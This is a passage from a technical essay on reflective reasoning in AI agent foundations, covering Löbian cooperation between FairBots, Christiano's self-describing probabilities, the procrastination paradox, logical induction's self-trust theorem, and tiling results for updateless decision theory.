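FairBot and its copy cooperate if the limit k on proof length is large enough. Let p(k) be the claim that they cooperate with limit k. If p(k) has a short enough proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. T can prove this for all k, so by Critch's theorem it proves p(k) for all large k. The result extends to programs with different code, as long as each cooperates when it can prove that the other will.

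Löb's theorem prevents a parent from trusting its successor's arithmetic, but it also lets two agents rely on each other's cooperation. The cases differ because FairBot's program makes p(k) true whenever it finds a proof of p(k), while no agent's program can make a false arithmetic statement, such as 3 × 5 = 12, true.

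## What probabilistic reasoning offers instead

An agent that acts only on proof cannot use a sentence it has neither proved nor refuted, whereas many agents would give such a sentence a probability. The parent in the register task might then build a successor because it is 99.9 percent confident that the successor will choose a good setting. This might also avoid the Löbian obstacle, since the proof of Löb's theorem relies on conditions that the predicate "has a high probability" may not meet.

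### Probabilities that describe themselves

An agent judging another agent of its own kind has to reason about its own probabilities, so its language needs a term for them. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed how to add one. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

Let Pr(A) be the probability the agent gives to a sentence A, and let P(⌜A⌝) be the agent's own term for that number. The probabilities are *coherent* if we can assign each possible interpretation of the language a weight, with the weights adding up to 1 and Pr(A) equal to the total weight of the interpretations in which A is true. The agent gives probability 1 to every axiom of some theory T, such as ZFC.

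Ideally, Pr(A) would lie between two numbers exactly when the agent is certain that P(⌜A⌝) does. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows why this is impossible. Let G be the sentence "P(⌜G⌝) is less than 1." If Pr(G) is less than 1, the agent is certain of this, so it is certain of G, and Pr(G) is 1. If Pr(G) is 1, the agent is certain that P(⌜G⌝) is less than 1, so Pr(G) must be less than 1. Christiano and colleagues therefore keep only one direction, for all rational numbers a and b:

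If a < Pr(A) < b, then Pr(a < P(⌜A⌝) < b) = 1.

An agent that gives A a probability of 30 percent is then certain that the probability it gives A is between 29 and 31 percent, and also that it is between 29.999 and 30.001 percent, but it need not be certain that it is exactly 30 percent.

To see how this helps, let K be the sentence "you give this sentence a probability of less than 30 percent":

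1. If Pr(K) were below 30 percent, the agent would be certain of this, so it would be certain of K. Pr(K) would then be 100 percent.
2. If Pr(K) were above 30 percent, the agent would be certain of this too, so it would be certain that K is false. Pr(K) would then be 0.
3. So Pr(K) is exactly 30 percent.

Line 3 contains no contradiction, because every interval the agent is certain about includes numbers on both sides of 30 percent. The agent is 30 percent confident that its figure is very slightly below 30 percent, and 70 percent confident that it is not.

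Christiano and colleagues prove that suitable probabilities exist for every sentence at once:

1. Consider all the coherent ways of assigning probabilities that give T probability 1. They form a *convex* set, which means that any weighted average of two of them also belongs to it.
2. For any such assignment Q, write down every true statement of the form "Q gives A a probability between a and b," using the symbol P for Q.
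3. Let f(Q) be the set of assignments that are certain of all these statements.
4. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some Q belongs to its own f(Q). This Q describes itself correctly.

The sentence K shows how the last step works. If Q gives K less than 30 percent, every assignment in f(Q) gives it 100 percent, and if Q gives it more, every assignment gives it 0. If Q gives it exactly 30 percent, the statements in step 2 don't settle whether K is true, so f(Q) allows any probability from 0 to 100 percent, including 30 percent.

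### What the agent cannot know about itself

When the agent reasons about its own probabilities, it can't move from each instance to the general claim. For every positive whole number m, the agent is certain that its probability for K is within 1/m of 30 percent. If the probability is within 1/m of 30 percent for every m, it is exactly 30 percent, and K is false. But the agent gives only 70 percent to K being false, so it gives the general claim at most 70 percent.

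The agent cannot believe in its own reflection principle either. Let R be the claim that P is coherent and that the reflection principle holds for every sentence. *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* proves that Pr(R) must be 0. One way to show this uses the sentence G, "if R is true, then P(⌜G⌝) is less than 1":

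1. Suppose that R is true and P(⌜G⌝) is less than 1. By the reflection principle, P gives probability 1 to "P(⌜G⌝) is less than 1." This implies G, so P(⌜G⌝) is 1, which is a contradiction.
2. So if R is true, P(⌜G⌝) is 1, and G is false. If R is false, G is trivially true.
3. The agent can follow this reasoning, so Pr(G) = 1 − Pr(R). If Pr(R) is more than 0, then Pr(G) is less than 1.
4. By the reflection principle, the agent is then certain that P(⌜G⌝) is less than 1. This implies G, so Pr(G) is 1, which contradicts line 3.

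The agent can be certain that its probabilities are coherent, but then it must also be certain that the reflection principle fails for some sentence, even though the principle holds for every sentence. This ended the hope that an agent with a little confidence in the principle could build on that confidence by repeatedly assuming the principle. The agent can be certain of some versions of a weaker principle about expected values, which lets overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

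The existence proof also gives no method for computing the probabilities. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* takes up Christiano's question of whether a formula can define probabilities that correctly describe themselves through that same formula. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that no probabilities that arithmetic can define give 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. If they did, "has probability 1" would define truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

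### Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

In 2013, Armstrong observed that the proof of Löb's theorem fails when "provable" is replaced with "probable". Let □A mean that P(⌜A⌝) is at least 99 percent. The proof uses the third derivability condition, □A → □□A. But an agent whose probability for A is exactly 99 percent can be certain only that this probability is above 98.9 percent, 98.99 percent, or any other figure below 99 percent, while the proof requires the full 99 percent at that step.

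This leaves open whether some other proof would work, but Armstrong also gave a counterexample. Take the sentence 3 × 5 = 12, and suppose the agent knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1:

1. The agent can prove that 3 × 5 is not 12, so it is certain that it gives this at least 98 percent.
2. So it is certain that it gives 3 × 5 = 12 at most 2 percent.
3. So it is certain that if it gives 3 × 5 = 12 at least 99 percent, then 3 × 5 = 12. This conditional holds because its first half is false.

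If Löb's theorem applied, the agent would now be certain that 3 × 5 = 12, but the agent is not certain of this. An agent that reasons by proof cannot use this argument, because it would first have to prove that its theory does not prove 3 × 5 = 12, which amounts to proving the theory consistent.

The escape depends on using probabilities that no program can list. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers adding to a formal theory S the principle that every theorem of S has probability 1. Even though a sentence can have probability 1 without being true, a consistent S cannot contain this principle about itself along with the rule that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. With both, S would prove that 0 = 1 has probability 0 and is therefore not a theorem. S would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.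 A designer can consistently add the principle for a sound S, but the enlarged theory has further theorems that the principle doesn't cover, so the hierarchy of theories returns.

With Christiano's probabilities, a parent can rely on a successor that uses the same probabilities and writes a setting only if it is at least 99 percent confident that the setting is good. If the parent is certain that every theorem of T has probability 1, it can reason that T proves by a finite calculation that each bad setting is not good, so the successor gives probability 0 to that setting being good. However, the parent gains nothing by asking the successor. Coherent probabilities already give 1 to every theorem, however long its proof, so the parent and the successor assign the same probability to each setting being good. This is a poor model of the Vingean principle, under which the successor should be able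 to work out things that the parent cannot.

Losing Löb's theorem also has a cost, as *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* points out. The theorem lets two copies of FairBot cooperate, and the argument does not carry over directly to agents that use probabilities. The proposed replacement is a lemma due to Payor, which a simple argument seems to extend to probabilities. Let C be the claim that two agents both cooperate. Suppose that each cooperates if it gives a probability of at least 99 percent to "□C → C":

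1. C implies "□C → C", so if C has a probability of at least 99 percent, so does "□C → C".
2. In that case both agents cooperate, because of how their programs work. So □C → C.
3. The agents can follow lines 1 and 2, so they are certain of "□C → C", and they both cooperate.

This argument does not use the third derivability condition, which is the one that fails.

### Procrastination returns

Fallenstein and Soares reported that Christiano's system is still subject to almost the same procrastination paradox. Suppose that all agents in an endless chain share one reflective set of probabilities. Let Q(n) be the claim that agent n or some later agent presses the button. Agent n waits if Pr(Q(n + 1)) is at least 99 percent and presses the button otherwise. We can then reason as follows:

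1. Suppose that Pr(Q(n + 1)) is below 99 percent.
2. Q(n + 2) implies Q(n + 1), so Pr(Q(n + 2)) is also below 99 percent.
3. By the reflection principle, the agents are certain of line 2.
4. Agent n + 1 presses the button in that case, so they are certain that it will. But then Pr(Q(n + 1)) is 100 percent, which contradicts line 1.
5. So Pr(Q(n + 1)) is at least 99 percent for every n, and every agent waits.

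If these probabilities are all above 99 percent, the agents are nearly certain that someone will press the button, but they are also certain that agent 1 will wait, that agent 2 will wait, and so on for every agent. Herreshoff's theories had a similar defect.

*reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds the same problem in a related model. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if the program itself consults the oracle. Suppose each agent must press the button if the oracle assigns a probability below 1 to a later press, and may do anything otherwise. The oracle must then assign probability 1 to a later press at every step, so every agent is free to wait.

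Fallenstein suggested limiting such agents to goals for which sufficiently late actions make little difference, such as earning a reward that shrinks with every delay. But the discussion of reflective oracles includes the question of whether a wonderful civilization that eventually died could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasted forever. If it couldn't, a designer would have to misrepresent the goal to avoid the paradox.

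### Logical induction and self-trust

Real agents have to think before they know what follows from their axioms. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a program, called a *logical inductor*, whose probabilities improve as it thinks. On each day n, it assigns probabilities Pₙ to sentences, while a slow process supplies it with more and more theorems.

The traditional argument for obeying the laws of probability is that if you violate them, a bookmaker could offer you bets that you would accept and be sure to lose money on. As Demski and colleagues explain, this assumes the bookmaker knows exactly as much as you do. That assumption is hard to apply to someone who hasn't finished working out what follows from their beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues instead treat probabilities as prices, and require only that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits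 from them while risking a limited amount.

A logical inductor's average expectation of its own future probability is close to its present one. This is not enough for trust. Suppose an agent gives A 50 percent today and expects to give it either 90 percent or 10 percent next year, with equal chances. The average is 50 percent, but the agent could still believe that A is false whenever its later self gives it 90 percent. The self-trust theorem excludes such beliefs. It states that

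Eₙ[I(Aₙ) × Ind(Pₘ(Aₙ) > pₙ)] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[Ind(Pₘ(Aₙ) > pₙ)].

Here m = f(n) is a later day, for a suitable function f, and Eₙ is the expected value on day n. I(Aₙ) is 1 if Aₙ is true and 0 otherwise. "Ind" is 0 when the later probability is at most pₙ, rises steadily above that, and reaches 1 when the probability exceeds pₙ by a small margin, δₙ. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n grows.

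For example, suppose pₙ is 90 percent and the agent sees a 20 percent chance that its later self's confidence in Aₙ will be clearly above that. The agent must then assign a probability of at least about 18 percent to both its later self being more than 90 percent confident and Aₙ being true. So if it assumes that its later self will be more than 90 percent confident in Aₙ, it should be at least about 90 percent confident too.

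The margin δₙ is necessary because of sentences like "on day m, I will give this sentence at most 90 percent." This sentence is false if the later probability is even slightly above 90 percent, so with a sharp cutoff the agent would be wrong to trust its later self. The later probability gets closer and closer to 90 percent, so with a fixed margin, such as 1 percent, both sides of the inequality approach zero and the theorem still holds.

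Unlike Christiano's agent, a logical inductor can trust a later self that knows more than it does. But the theorem that shows this holds only in the limit and gives no day by which any shortfall in that trust will be small. It applies to sequences of sentences that a program can list efficiently. It also covers only the inductor's own later probabilities, not those of a successor that calculates probabilities in some other way. Most importantly, the theorem is limited to beliefs, so the agent might trust its later self's beliefs but still want to change how that self acts on them.

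The button also remains a problem. Suppose that agent n uses the probabilities for day n, and again waits if it is at least 99 percent confident that a later agent will press the button. If infinitely many agents pressed it, every claim that a later agent will press it would be true and would eventually be confirmed. Logical inductors learn to give high probabilities to such a series of claims before the proofs arrive, so from some day on the probabilities would be above 99 percent and nobody would press. Only finitely many agents can therefore press the button. After the last press, if there is one, every agent is wrong to be at least 99 percent confident of a later press.

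### Agents that maximize expected utility

A result about actions needs a *decision theory*, a rule for choosing actions given an agent's probabilities and goals. Some well-known rules make an agent want to change itself. Suppose someone who can predict you perfectly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, they pay you 100 dollars, but only if you would have paid on heads. If you are someone who would pay, you gain 45 dollars on average. But an agent that considers only its prospects after seeing heads will refuse, so before the flip it would prefer to rewrite itself into one that pays.

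*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this by choosing the action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. Demski and colleagues study two versions. UDT 1.1 chooses a complete *policy*, an action for every situation, in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues assume that only the agent's outward behavior affects how well it does. Any self-modifying policy then has the same value as one that behaves identically without self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that plans everything at once never has to trust a later decision.

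UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, in the situation where the agent needs it, which can cause coordination problems. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It earns 10 dollars for choosing green both times, 5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red too.

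To exclude such cases, Demski and colleagues first assume that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good. Tiling follows quickly, but they object that this just assumes that the agent considers its own decisions good. Their main theorem requires the agent to reason about how it will decide. Suppose that the agent does something in the morning and sets the registers in the evening. In the morning, it could also modify itself to fix the evening setting. The theorem has five assumptions:

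- Limited Self-Modification: a modification fixes one action in one other situation, and that action cannot be a further modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: fixing the evening setting is worth the same as only pretending to fix it in the morning and then choosing that setting anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent works out which pair of morning and evening actions has the highest expected utility. It expects to do at least as well by leaving the evening action to "whatever this calculation picks" as by naming the action.
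- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the evening action that looks best by itself is also part of the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will choose the evening action that looks best by itself, although it need not know which action that is.

The proof compares a modification with the best ordinary morning action:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the modification is worth the same as some pair of ordinary actions.
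2. That pair is worth no more than the best pair.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best morning action combined with whatever evening action the joint calculation picks.
4. By Action Coordination, we can replace this evening action with the one that looks best by itself.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already expects to choose that action, so assuming it adds nothing.
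6. So the modification is worth no more than the best ordinary morning action.

The agent does not need to predict its evening setting, and no step requires a proof that its later reasoning is sound. However, the theorem shows only that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself, so it might still do so if the two options are tied.

### Does the agent know how good its choice will be?

Demski and colleagues regard Faith in Joint Argmax as a weakness because it requires much more than knowing that the calculation picks the best action. The agent must value the unknown result at least as highly as it would if it knew which action the calculation picked. They concede that this assumption almost violates the Vingean principle.

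In the register task, suppose the agent already knows in the morning that 2 and 6 earns 20 dollars, but sees a 10 percent chance that it will miscalculate in the evening and pick 3 and 5. Leaving the choice until the evening is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −82 dollars, so the agent would do better to fix the evening setting in the morning. Faith in Joint Argmax rules out this kind of doubt, which is one of the main reasons a real agent might not trust its later self.

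An agent that reasons about its own expected values also needs to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Demski and colleagues suggest using Christiano's system, but note that it is not computationally feasible. Logical induction is more realistic. But UDT relies on the agent's initial beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent that kept to commitments based on them would act more or less at random.

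They would like the agent to use what it learns unless it has a reason not to. In the coin problem, suppose the coin may be biased and you see some practice flips first. If the predictor asks what you would do after those particular flips, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over every series of flips you might have seen, you should ignore them. A suitable agent would treat the results of its own thinking the same way, but it is not clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns only by thinking. One option is to count its complete set of beliefs as the observation, but a sentence listing them all is too long for the inductor to have given it a probability yet.

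Sam Eisenstat has proposed a version of logical induction that extends to such long sentences. Martín Soto and Demski had already tried in 2023 to build a form of UDT on logical induction, but the result was not a very good version of UDT and did not lead to a tiling theorem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that Eisenstat's version, with some further conditions, would be enough.

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an anonymous manuscript from after September 2025, tries to weaken Faith in Joint Argmax. It allows the agent to undervalue its later choice by ε, and shows that a modification can then look better by at most ε. In the register task, ε is 102 dollars, the difference between 20 and −82. The manuscript argues that the average error shrinks to zero for an agent that faces the same choices repeatedly and learns from the results.

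An average can hide serious exceptions, though. If the agent made a large error on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would make 100 such errors in the first 10,000 days. Its average error would still shrink to zero, but on each of those days the agent might prefer to rewrite itself, and a single rewrite might remove the property the designer wanted to keep.

The manuscript also replaces one strong assumption with others. In one version, the agent's choice in one situation must carry no information about its choice in another. A second version drops this condition, but the agent may settle for a policy that is not the best overall. In a third, the agent tries every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. An agent that explored the registers this way would repeatedly write 3 and 5, losing 1,000 dollars each time. The proofs also use the further conditions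 on logical induction that Demski and colleagues only conjectured would work. The agent and its later self must also share one system of estimates, and the manuscript leaves open what happens if a successor has its own.

### An error margin instead of a level

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* presents probabilities as an alternative to a tower of languages, each describing the truths of the one below. It does not discuss contextual theories of truth, but the same comparison applies to them. In a contextual theory, if someone proves the Liar in context c, the Liar is true only in a larger context. An agent that reasons about the sentence K with probabilities stays in the same language but gives up exact knowledge of the probability it assigns to K. An error margin, which can be as small as we like, replaces the higher level.

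This lets every agent in a chain have the same probabilities and the same tolerance for error, whereas C-REF requires each successor to have a lower index. But an agent still cannot make the most general claim about itself. Christiano's agent cannot give a probability above zero to its being coherent and satisfying the reflection principle for every sentence, just as a contextualist cannot speak of what is true in absolutely every context.

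### Results on the five tests

The three approaches provide different kinds of trust. The first two let an agent rely on probabilities, while UDT provides trust in the sense that the agent has no preference for a modification.

| Test | Christiano's probabilities | Logical induction | UDT 1.0, under the five assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless tiling | No loss of strength, but no successor knows more than its parent | Covers later beliefs in the limit, but not actions | Passes for later choices by the same agent |
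| From each to all | Fails for claims about its own probabilities | Can become more confident, but need not become certain | Depends on the agent's probabilities |
| Own program | Can rely on a copy with the same probabilities | No result about choosing programs | Passes: no strict preference for a change |
| Outside provers | Passes if the other machine uses the same probabilities | Passes in the limit for a machine that runs the same inductor | Not covered |
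| Procrastination | Fails: every agent can wait | Fails: every agent waits from some day on | Not ruled out |

Despite its name, logical induction's "self-trust" theorem can also apply to outside provers. The theorem is about the numbers that a certain program produces on day m, so it holds whether the agent or a faster server runs the program.

UDT 1.0 does not determine whether anyone presses the button, because an agent that is certain of a later press expects the same utility from pressing as from waiting. If every agent breaks this tie by waiting, nobody presses. UDT 1.1 avoids this if it evaluates each policy correctly, since a policy of always waiting never achieves the goal. But it does so by planning every agent's action in advance, which the Vingean principle was meant to exclude.
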